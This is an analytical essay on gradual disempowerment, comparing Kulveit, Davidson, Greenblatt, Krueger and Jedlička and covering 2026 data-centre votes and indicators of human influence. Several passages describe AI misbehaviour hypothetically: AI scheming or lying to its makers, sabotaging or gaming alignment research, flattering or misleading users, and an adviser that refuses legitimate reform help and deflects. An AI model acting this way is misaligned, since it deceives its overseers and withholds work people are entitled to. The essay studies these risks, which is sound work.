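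Another reply to Kulveit is that AI could make the messages of groups that favour human control as entertaining as those of groups that favour AI control, so that people can choose the message they prefer. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire although his ideas threatened it. A flatterer with Voltaire's wit might have been more popular there, but such wit was rare, and AI could make it common. Suppose the groups that favour human control pay for 1% of AI-written content and the others pay for 99%. If 1% is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the side that pays for 99% will be no more entertaining.

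This is a good argument about quality, but it leaves out quantity. If someone sees 200 posts a day and the software picks them in proportion to what exists, only two will favour human control, however witty they are. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure can matter more. The side with fewer posts would do much better if people sought out what they read, or told their own AI systems what to look for.

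Some people who make this argument also hope that AI writers in open competition would persuade humanity to give up power only if doing so were right. The persuasion experiments are discouraging, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People might be harder to mislead if they could ask a second AI system to check the claims, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

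Researchers could test Kulveit's claim about preferences by giving randomly chosen people different AI companions or news feeds for a year, then letting everyone choose freely. If their tastes still differed long afterward, that would support Kulveit's view. If people mostly went back to what they had liked before, as the volunteers in the persuasion experiments mostly did, that would support Davidson's view.

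If Davidson's mechanism is right, people will abandon AI products once the harm becomes obvious, and they will admire and imitate the users who do well. A harmful product that kept growing for years after its effects were common knowledge would count against him, especially if it grew among people who could easily afford something better. To test the reply about cheap wit, researchers could study whether well-funded campaigns beat poorly funded ones that use the same AI models.

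To test whether the need for human carriers still limits which ideas spread, researchers would have to study ideas that lose their human backers. If such ideas usually faded even while AI systems kept repeating them, people would still be necessary carriers. If some kept winning followers even though nobody paid to promote them and existing followers were plainly worse off, the limit would have weakened in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

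## How losses in one system spread to the others

People have often used one societal system to correct another. If people lost influence over the economy, they could still vote for a government that taxed AI companies, and if that government stopped listening, they could campaign against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work against gradual disempowerment, because influence in one system can be used for any purpose in another, repairing one system puts more strain on another, and similar incentives operate in all of them.

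### Why the systems may not correct each other

A government can restrain a company, but the company can also lobby the government, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that cultural movements have persuaded states to write discrimination into law, and that states have used their control of information to justify seizing property. They also noted in early 2025 that most of the largest social media sites belonged to companies investing heavily in advanced AI, so the companies that stand to gain most from AI own many of the places where people argue about it.

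Tobacco is also a good example of correction. Researchers published the evidence, American states sued, governments taxed and restricted cigarettes, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. But this took more than half a century, and the industry depended on human customers throughout.

Using one system to repair another can also shift the burden without removing it. Suppose a family earns 40,000 a year and receives another 5,000 from the state. Automation then ends its wages, and the state raises its payments to 60,000. The family's income is a third higher, but if the government stopped the payments, the family would lose all of it, compared with 11% before automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost theirs over the state.

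"Gradual Disempowerment" describes the same problem with other repairs. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they read about the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it more responsive, but also more vulnerable if AI had already changed what voters want.

Moving a burden from one system to another can still be sensible. Governments that insure bank deposits have taken over the job of preventing bank runs, and depositors are safer as a result. A state with honest elections and independent courts might look after people's incomes better than a labour market that no longer has demand for their work. Moving that burden to the state fails only if the state is also losing its reasons to serve people.

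Common incentives make it more likely that the economy, the state and culture will all stop serving people. A company, a ministry and a broadcaster can each save money by replacing people with AI, whatever the other two do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system has a 20% chance of ceasing to serve people. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the risks are independent, but 20% if a single cause would make them all fail together.

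This last argument involves no feedback between the three systems. A common cause could make them all decline even if none of them affected the others. Even clear evidence that they declined together would therefore not establish that losses spread from one to another.

### The loop, with invented numbers

Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three systems, and that each point they lose in one system costs them g points in each of the other two in the next round. If they first lose 1 point in the economy, they then lose g in the state and g in culture, or 2g in total. Each of those losses spreads in turn, so the total is

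1 + 2g + (2g)² + … = 1/(1 − 2g),

provided that g is below 0.5. At g = 0.4 the total is 5, made up of about 2.1 points in the economy and 1.4 in each of the others. At g = 0.5 people lose another whole point in every round, so the losses never stop while they have influence left to lose.

People may also respond to losses by striking, suing or voting. If they win back r points in the next round for each point lost, the total becomes

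1/(1 − 2g + r).

| Spread to each other system (g) | Recovery (r) | Total lost after a first loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | About 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

A modest recovery can turn an unlimited loss into a limited one, but the total loss is still larger than the first loss whenever r is below 2g. An unlimited loss can also be slow. At g = 0.5 with no recovery, people would lose all 300 of their points after about 300 rounds, or three centuries if each round lasted a year.

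Nobody has measured g or r, and a rough measurement might not help much because, with no recovery, raising g from 0.4 to 0.45 doubles the total from 5 to 10. The values would probably also change over time. For example, strikes work because employers need workers, so r could fall as people lose influence. This possibility matters more to the argument than any starting value.

### Steady drift or sudden collapse

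Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a different account of gradual risk, in which many smaller AI harms could accumulate and weaken society and its ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In terms of the loop, if r falls from 0.6 to 0 while g stays at 0.4, the same initial loss of 1 ends as 5 instead of 1.25.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Household devices are easy to hack, and criminals can use them to attack power grids. Societies cope with each problem for a while. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information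 enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that they were much less connected than today's. She uses COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can now become a global one. Connection also helped scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and develop effective vaccines within a year. Her story is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it.

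Humans could steadily lose control to AI without any triggering event. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the power stays on and the economy may be booming, so someone watching for blackouts and market crashes would find nothing wrong. Permanent drift of this kind is also partly incompatible with a prolonged collapse. If AI-run power grids and supply chains failed for long, people who could farm, repair machines or keep order would become valuable again. Drift can be permanent only if AI systems are reliable enough that those people are never needed again. But drift could make a later collapse much worse, because fewer people would still have the necessary skills.

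### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out most of what people do when they dislike a change. He says they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat the public as onlookers. He considers this a form of technological determinism, because it assumes that technology advances and people merely adapt. He thinks several social processes could slow, divert or reverse the slide towards disaster.

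People act on what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers who blame AI for redundancies may turn against it even if bad management caused them. Beliefs become politically important when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposing a movement of people who have lost work or independence. Many of those losing work this time would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

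He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy tightly, and the United States has given its AI companies unusual freedom. Early choices can be hard to undo, such as Parliament's 1846 decision in a dispute over the width of British railway tracks. Close relationships with AI could also divide people. Some could grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others could feel that AI threatens their freedom and try to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance.

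Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that happens because people expect that point to arrive. The break must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a slow regulator doesn't count. The expected technology might then never arrive, because people reacted to the predictions by stopping it.

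The complaint about feedback is somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and she asks when stabilising feedback would stop being able to contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and explain why they might not. But neither account covers in any detail who would resist, what they would demand or when they might win. In terms of the loop, Jedlička has good reasons to think that r is above zero, but he hasn't shown that it is large enough.

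His own historical examples had mixed results. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the machines spread despite the attacks. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s did better, since many farmers were slow to replace the machines. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots gave more support to parliamentary reformers in 1831. The reform that followed gave the vote to many middle-class men, but to almost none of the labourers.

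American film and television writers had clearer success in 2023, when they went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage.

Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power, and that he hasn't specified when each process would become decisive. These concessions make his forecast hard to refute, because decades of quiet would be consistent with a social singularity that hadn't happened yet.

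### The political reaction of 2025 and 2026

American politics has provided an early test of whether people would stay passive. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that was meant to stop states from regulating AI for years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The dispute continued into the 2026 elections. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a central question for the political groups spending money on AI was whether national rules should override state laws.

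The public had become hostile to AI by then. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% of people opposed having data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, in their communities.

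On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that citizens, rather than elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group on one side of the dispute, claimed that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, but the industry's spending clearly didn't determine the results.

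Money had a less obvious effect on elections to Congress, where two rival networks spent heavily:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
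| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone doesn't explain the result. In South Carolina, a committee linked to Leading the Future helped spend millions on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

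The victory over Bores also had a downside. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The employees' views limited a very rich man's political spending, so influence passed from culture to the economy and then to the state, the direction Jedlička would expect. Before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's groups had also changed their tactics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections.

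Lobbyists still have an advantage in Congress, because it is easier to block a law than to pass one. A federal AI law must get through both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. An opponent needs to win at only one of these stages. But the same obstacles make it hard to pass a federal law that overrides state laws, as the industry's supporters found in 2025.

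How much of this was the public's influence is also debatable. Both networks promote AI and rely largely on technology money, so part of the contest over regulation was between AI companies. Voters also had other concerns, and the Democrats did well across the country. The local votes are better evidence of public influence because voters answered a specific question and got what they chose. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, chose not to restrict data centres, and that decision also took effect.

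### Regained influence or slower adoption?

Slowing AI down would make each round of the loop last longer but leave g and r unchanged, so people would eventually lose just as much influence. To reduce the total loss, they would have to weaken the connections that spread losses or get better at regaining lost influence.

Many of the November measures mainly delay new data centres. Some pause construction for 180 days, and many apply only to sites that would use more than about 25 megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review predicts that demand for data centres will remain strong and that existing ones may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition. If so, the measures would partly benefit the companies that built first.

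Other measures give residents a power they can use more than once. Some towns now require voters' consent for large projects. The New Republic describes a measure in Kansas that bans for ten years any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse the ban, so a council couldn't repeal it to please a developer.

A town that refuses a data centre influences where companies put their computers, but not what people let AI decide. The owner of the furniture company could live in a town with no data centre and still run her business on software hosted a thousand miles away. If enough towns refused, computing might become expensive enough to slow adoption everywhere, or companies might build in places with fewer restrictions. The divergence between countries that Jedlička predicts doesn't guarantee people a say over AI either. It makes a uniform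 loss of human control less likely, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could be those where people have the least influence. A government that controls AI tightly may also give its citizens no say in how it does so.

Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists the voters' motives as electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. Local control is close to the concern about lost influence, but somebody worried mainly about her electricity bill might drop her opposition if the developer paid it. She would also be reacting to a nearby building rather than to superhuman AI she expects in the future. The elections are therefore good evidence of the mobilisation that Jedlička describes, but not yet of a social singularity. AI developers' pauses in 2026 came closer to redirecting the technology, but they followed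 security incidents rather than public votes.

Slower adoption could still be valuable if people used the time to secure rights that a later government would find hard to withdraw. In 2026, most voters still had jobs and paid taxes, their governments needed their work and their taxes, and politicians had reason to fear them. A recovery under those conditions is weak evidence that people could recover after losing that leverage, but it gives them a chance to protect their influence before they lose it.

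## Would AI that does what its owners want prevent the loss?

If AI systems are very capable and reliably do what their owners want, owners can ask them whether human owners are losing control and what to do about it. Many AI safety researchers therefore think that getting AI to do what its owners want, known as intent alignment, would leave at least some humans in charge.

Paul Christiano raised this objection before the 2025 paper, in response to an early version of the production web, the story in which automated companies use up the world's resources. He pointed out that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything and trade with other automated companies, and he asked at what point it would start using its resources in ways its shareholders would hate. The researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger put similar questions to Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, and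 Tom Davidson developed the objection at greater length in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*.

Their versions differ, but the shared argument is roughly this:

1. At least the people who run companies and governments will have AI systems that serve them and tell them the truth.
2. These systems will warn them if they are about to lose control.
3. They don't want to lose it.
4. They can change course, alone or by agreement with their rivals, without giving up much.
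5. So at least some humans will stay in charge.

The conclusion is modest, since "some humans" might mean a few dozen people. Greenblatt said that a typical person shouldn't find it reassuring.

His version relies least on cooperation. He expects shareholders, board members and politicians to selfishly guard their own power, and thinks this would be enough to prevent the loss of human control. Few people who run an organisation would hand it to an AI system that served only the organisation's mission, because they would give up their own authority. If a few organisations did escape human control, everyone else could take them to court.

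Roger thinks three conditions will probably hold. AI systems won't lie outrageously or tamper with measurements if their makers try to prevent it. No powerful society will give AI systems strong property rights before it is confident they are aligned. There won't be a world war so desperate that risking humanity's destruction looks sensible. If all three hold, owners can redirect their AI systems, and voters can remove a government that builds golden statues to AI gods while people starve.

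He guessed that there was a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme, meaning secretly work against its makers, and a 10% chance that it would lie outrageously even if it didn't scheme. Together these give about a 28% chance that the first condition fails (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). He also agreed that the feedback between societal systems would make a condition hard to restore once it was lost.

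### Copying the winning strategy

The fourth step relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI could do anything an unaligned AI system could do to gain influence. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If she did, the first player could make any opening move and then use her strategy himself, since an extra mark never hurts the player who makes it. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

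*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied this idea to the future of humanity. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Christiano cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that if the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, all 100 parties should expect equal shares. Humans would then keep 99% of the influence.

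Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. People care about things other than their influence over the distant future. If the AI spent everything on gaining influence and people spent only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI's share of influence would rise from 1% to about 9% (1 / (1 + 9.9)). He considers this a one-time loss that leaves people with most of the influence. It may also be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue simple, measurable goals than ones that pursue what people value. And people have to stay alive, so their opponents can threaten their survival.

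Taylor's argument also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. Critics have shown why this matters with a simple game in which two players, A and B, compete for control. A values winning at 3, B winning at 2, and both sides being ruined at 0. B values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If she passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

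If A passes, B will press the button, because 60% of 3 is better than 50% of 3. A expects 1.2 from passing (60% of 2), 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so she surrenders immediately. She could have copied B's strategy, but that would be a bad choice for someone who cares about avoiding ruin.

The game is a good reason to doubt that decent people with aligned AI would keep their share of influence against ruthless opponents, but a weaker reason to expect all humans to lose. If B is a ruthless dictator, a human is still in charge after A surrenders. Humanity as a whole loses only if B has already lost control of its own AI.

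### AI that serves the institution

Kulveit mainly disputes the first step. He expects companies and governments to align their AI with the institution rather than with the person nominally in charge. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. They get status, money and some power in return for doing what keeps the company growing or the state strong, mostly without noticing the exchange. He also doubts that any developer is seriously trying to align AI with a single individual.

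In a reply to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that politicians face a dilemma. AI that served the state would leave them without real power, but AI that served the president personally would create a dictatorship, which he thinks citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

Davidson asked why politicians wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. A fairly good answer to the second question is that institutions often pursue other purposes. The Australian department behind Robodebt was supposed to support people in need, but for years it demanded money that many of them didn't owe. The first question is harder to answer, because although a prime minister may be constrained by her office, she would surely notice if it stopped responding to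 her altogether.

Ordinary people could have their own AI too. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI systems that are trained on individual shareholders' preferences and vote on their behalf. Small investors rarely have time to study every proposal, so this could give them influence that they now leave to fund managers.

Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and states would get AI too, and could afford better systems. He imagines individuals starting with 60% of the power to act strategically in the world, and companies and states with 20% each. Suppose, with further invented numbers, that AI doubles what individuals can do but multiplies what companies and states can do by ten. The individuals' share then falls to 23% (120 out of 520).

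Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but its lawyers are human and she might outwit them. If both sides used AI, the company could buy far more computing power for its case. Its AI systems could also share information and follow one plan, while individuals' systems pursued millions of different aims.

Some readers replied that AI representatives might cooperate much better than people do, at least where their users share values. One reader suggested that a government could give every citizen an equally powerful representative and let them all debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Kulveit agrees that representatives would help somewhat, but thinks people also need a state committed to empowering them. How much representatives would help depends on how often the stronger AI wins a negotiation. Kulveit's research group tried to study this by having AI systems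 of different strengths bargain, but it cut nearly all of this work for lack of money.

### Obedience and conflicting wishes

Even an AI system that served one person faithfully would have to deal with her conflicting wishes, a difficulty Kulveit calls "self-unalignment". A minister may want both to keep control of her department and to be home by six. Telling an AI system to do what she wants doesn't settle whether it should handle her files so that she can leave on time or make her read them so that she stays in control.

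The researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom", according to which AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences won't make them wise. Some people would rather not cause trouble or have their beliefs questioned, so an AI adviser that keeps quiet may be giving them what they want, even if the result is disastrous for them. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available, so better advice won't necessarily change what they do.

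Developers could instead train AI to give more weight to the wishes people would have after careful thought. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* suggests that the systems it proposes could eventually predict how shareholders would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. Such a system might make better decisions, but it could vote against what its owner says she wants. Byrnes points out that an AI system designed to make people wiser would in a sense be manipulating them, so they wouldn't be fully in control.

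Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that does what its developer wants and isn't terrible at resolving conflicts between the developer's wishes. He accepts that it wouldn't happen with AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But the two sides disagree even when they use the same definition. Davidson replied that if AI resolved such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

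The objection can still hold even if many people ignore good advice. If only 1% of people listened, and they kept their share of influence while everyone else lost theirs, humans would still have 1% of their influence. That would be an enormous loss, but not a complete one, and those people could try to help the rest.

### Davidson's estimate

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that a scenario where alignment is solved but all humans are still disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about those two risks, rather than as a major risk of its own.

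The estimate is only a ratio, so if the chance of the other outcomes were 30%, the chance of this one would be 3%, which is still high for a permanent loss of human control. David Krueger objected that gradual disempowerment doesn't have to be as likely as a coup to deserve attention, and Davidson qualified his wording. The estimate also assumes that researchers have solved alignment, which Krueger thinks nobody should take for granted.

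If a few people held most of the power, everyone else, including the furniture company's former buyers and recruiters, would have about as little influence as in the future Kulveit fears. The main difference is that somebody at the top could still change direction.

Davidson also tried to construct a convincing story in which everyone loses power even though developers know how to align AI. In this story, AI companies could build truthful systems but stop selling them, because customers prefer flattery and truthful systems make the companies look bad. Governments choose AI that justifies their competitive policies. Some companies won't admit, even to their own staff, that their AI is misleading, so the owners have no honest adviser either. A few people still insist on the truth, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth, and others take their warnings as insults. They would lose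 a society-wide vote on how to use the resources of space.

Claude users approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices, which is some evidence for the first part of this story. But Davidson doubts the story as a whole. AI has to be truthful about things that people can check, and that honesty might carry over to things they can't. AI companies' employees also have good reasons to want accurate answers, and could use honest models internally even if the companies didn't sell them. The story could come true only if nearly every source of honest advice failed.

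### Could AI stay slightly misaligned?

Davidson thinks the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment involves AI that doesn't seek power but never quite serves people's interests. In this version, people have to compete by using systems that give them a little of what they want and devote more than 99% of the resources to something else. Krueger finds this sort of failure plausible because safer AI may perform worse, in which case competition could stop people from using a known solution.

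Davidson doubts that such a middling state would last. While people were gradually losing influence, they could assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, their successors would be better aligned and make more. If they made no progress, the most likely reason would be that they were sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

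Davidson allows for exceptions. AI systems might try to earn good ratings for their research without caring whether it worked, but also without sabotaging it. Alignment might also get harder as AI took on more complex work. Suppose each generation of AI fixes half of the flaws it inherits, but its new tasks introduce two more. The number of flaws then settles at four, because each generation fixes two and adds two. Davidson argues that a generation with fewer flaws would also be better at fixing them, which could break this balance. Whether it would depends on whether AI gets better at alignment faster than alignment gets harder.

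### A prime minister and her adviser

Suppose a prime minister's AI adviser tells her that the government has delegated too much to AI, and that within three years no minister will be able to overrule its AI systems without causing months of disruption. A rival state is delegating just as quickly, and its economy and army are growing faster than her country's.

Greenblatt and Davidson would expect her to act on the warning, if only because she likes being in power. She wouldn't have to slow down much. She could tell her AI systems to compete as hard as the rival's do, but to make sure she can always dismiss them. She could also call the rival leader, who also has an honest adviser and doesn't want to become a figurehead. Both leaders might then stay in power for life, regardless of what happened to everyone else.

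Krueger described a similar contest between two teams of humans and AI, in which the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A ask their AI for as much power as possible, while those in team B ask for the same on condition that they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and why B's condition should put it at much of a disadvantage. He worked through a version with two AI companies, in which B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the leader takes everything. If alignment is solved, B can have its AI pursue power just as A's does while still deferring to people about how to use it, so B wins about half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B might spend a month on safety, which Greenblatt supposes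 gives it a 50% chance of success. To win, B then has to start more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its humans stay in charge in only one case in six (1/3 × 1/2). He considers this an ordinary failure to align AI, not gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit would ask whose adviser the prime minister is talking to. He imagined an AI adviser that tells its user only a sweeping reform of government could prevent the loss of power, but then refuses to help because the advice might be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are supervising it. It offers mental health tips instead. A prime minister has more authority than an ordinary user, but she might get a similar answer if the reform meant overriding her own security services.

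A prime minister's wishes also conflict with each other. Krueger suggests that a perfectly obedient AI system might offer to build a successor that would keep its user ahead but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. A prime minister who feared defeat might accept. If later prime ministers kept making the same choice, the chance that seven such systems were all aligned would be about 48% (0.9^7). A prime minister might also accept great power for the rest of her life in return for letting AI act freely after her death. Each leader who accepted such a deal would put more pressure on the others to do the same.

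The call to her rival might fail too. Krueger notes that even when an agreement would benefit both sides, there may be no obviously right way to divide the gain. In his own case for the scenario, Davidson adds that her AI could trust the rival's AI only after inspecting its code and training data, but the rival won't allow an inspection by a system that might leak its secrets.

The optimistic account is more convincing if the prime minister controls her adviser and can keep the right to dismiss it without losing much. The choice of a risky successor shows that honest advice isn't always enough. But an adviser that offers her an option with a 10% chance of disaster at least lets her decide.

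### The facts in dispute

Roger and Kulveit disagree about how much control leaders have now. Roger observes that companies mostly benefit their shareholders, and that investors are happy to own businesses they don't understand. Kulveit thinks leaders have much less freedom than their titles suggest. Both descriptions fit present companies, because a chief executive can be unable to abandon growth and still make the shareholders rich. The important question is whether leaders could change an institution's direction once AI ran it, and nobody can observe that yet.

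The two sides also disagree about how people respond to honest warnings. Davidson thinks most of the work on the problem can wait because the process is gradual, so people will understand it much better once it has started and will have powerful AI to help them. Critics point to climate change, where governments have done too little despite decades of detailed scientific warnings. Roger replied that the world's prosperity would be difficult to explain if coordination were as hard as his critics believed. Waiting is also riskier if people lose the leverage to respond while they are learning what is happening.

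Perhaps the most important question is whether the cost of staying in control is one-time or ongoing. Greenblatt expects a roughly one-time cost, after which aligned AI can help keep its successors aligned. Krueger expects an ongoing cost, because people need expensive checks before they have good reason to trust even an aligned AI system, and competitors can skip those checks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful and careless groups each start with half of the world's resources. If the careful groups lose a fifth of theirs once and then grow as fast as the others, they keep about 44% of the total indefinitely. If they instead lose nothing but grow by 15% a year while the careless groups grow by 20%, their share falls to about 11% after 50 years and 1.4% after a century.

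## Measuring human influence and proposals for keeping it

In the last example, careful groups' share of the world's resources fell from half to 11% over 50 years, but by only about one percentage point in the first year. People could easily miss a loss that slow, so Kulveit and colleagues begin their list of remedies with ways to measure it.

| Proposed indicator | What it would detect | How it could mislead |
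|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | Income moving from human work to AI | Cheap AI can do most of the work and receive very little of the income |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that moves without human approval | Someone who clicks "approve" without reading counts as a supervisor |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Judgement passing from managers to AI | A manager who picks one of three options that AI prepared counts as the decision-maker |
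| Complexity of legislation | Laws that people can't follow without AI | Tax law was baffling long before AI, and a short law can give an AI system wide discretion |
| Human share of widely consumed content | AI replacing writers, musicians and film-makers | People can put their names on AI's work, and can write propaganda without any help |

The income indicator is hard to calculate because it is unclear how much income to attribute to AI. Suppose a company replaces staff who earned 60 with AI that costs 3. National accounts would show wages falling by 60 and the company's profit rising by 57. AI's income is 3 if statisticians count only what the company pays for it, or 60 if they also count the extra profit. Kulveit and colleagues want a category for AI separate from both labour and capital, so somebody would have to decide whether to count the 57 as income from AI or from capital.

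The content indicator works poorly for work that humans and AI produce together. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, a count of human authors might not change.

All five indicators track who does the work, handles the money or can understand the rules, but influence depends on whether the outcome would change if people wanted something else. For example, an owner whose AI system spends all her money as she would wish, and stops when she tells it to, has lost very little influence.

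### Putting a number on power

Some researchers have tried to define power mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a measure of power. The measure shouldn't depend on a guess about what people are likely to want, and it should reflect steering rather than luck. Its values of zero and one should have a clear meaning, and it should let someone calculate how much power a person has lost.

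A well-known measure, POWER, fails the first two. It averages the best results a person could achieve across many possible goals. Someone who receives a payoff of 100 whatever she does gets a high score, even though her actions make no difference. Another measure, empowerment, reflects how many different outcomes a person can reliably bring about. A prisoner who could choose among a thousand colours for his cell would score highly, so empowerment is a poor guide to whether people can get what they care about.

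A safer method is to count one person as more powerful than another only if she could do at least as well whatever her goals, and better for some of them. But this often can't rank two people, such as one who can choose her job but not her home and another who can choose his home but not his job. Sienicki and Sienicki's 0-to-1 scale has a similar difficulty, since it doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

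Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, nevertheless proposes a single number for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index:

C-HII = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity.

Production is the human share of widely consumed work, and selection is how often people, rather than AI, decide what to distribute. Participation reflects how much people deal with each other rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. The weights add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would help set them.

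Suppose a country scores 0.8 for human production, 0.6 for selection, 0.7 for participation and 0.3 for diversity. These scores are invented, and weighting them equally gives an index of 0.6. If production then falls to 0.5, selection to 0.5 and participation to 0.6, while diversity rises to 0.8 because AI's output becomes more varied, the index stays at 0.6.

Sahoo partly avoids this problem by tracking each component separately. If one falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators must investigate, and the companies involved have to justify themselves. But if the limit were five points, human production could fall by four points a year, from 80% to nothing in 20 years, without triggering an investigation. A fixed minimum would catch this, but the proposal has one only for diversity.

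*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against treating indicators of AI progress as trip wires that automatically set off a response, and recommends using them to organise continuing assessment. This is sensible when nobody knows how to interpret the indicators. But if human influence declines slowly, this approach lets officials postpone action at each yearly reassessment.

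Very little data exists so far. Sahoo's index is a proposal with no results for any country. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. Sharma and colleagues analysed a much larger source, 1.5 million conversations, but these concern individuals rather than societal systems.

### Testing whether objections work

A more direct test would be to record how often human objections change outcomes, and what it costs to object. The effect of objecting is

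P(outcome changes | people object) − P(outcome changes | they don't).

Suppose an AI system decides benefit claims, people object to 1,000 decisions in a year, and officials reverse 600. If officials would have reversed 50 of these without an objection, objecting raised the chance of a reversal by 55 percentage points. The next year an objection takes three days of paperwork instead of an hour, so only 100 people object, and 90 succeed. The success rate has risen from 60% to 90%, but reversals have fallen from 600 to 90. Anyone who reported only the success rate would think people had gained influence.

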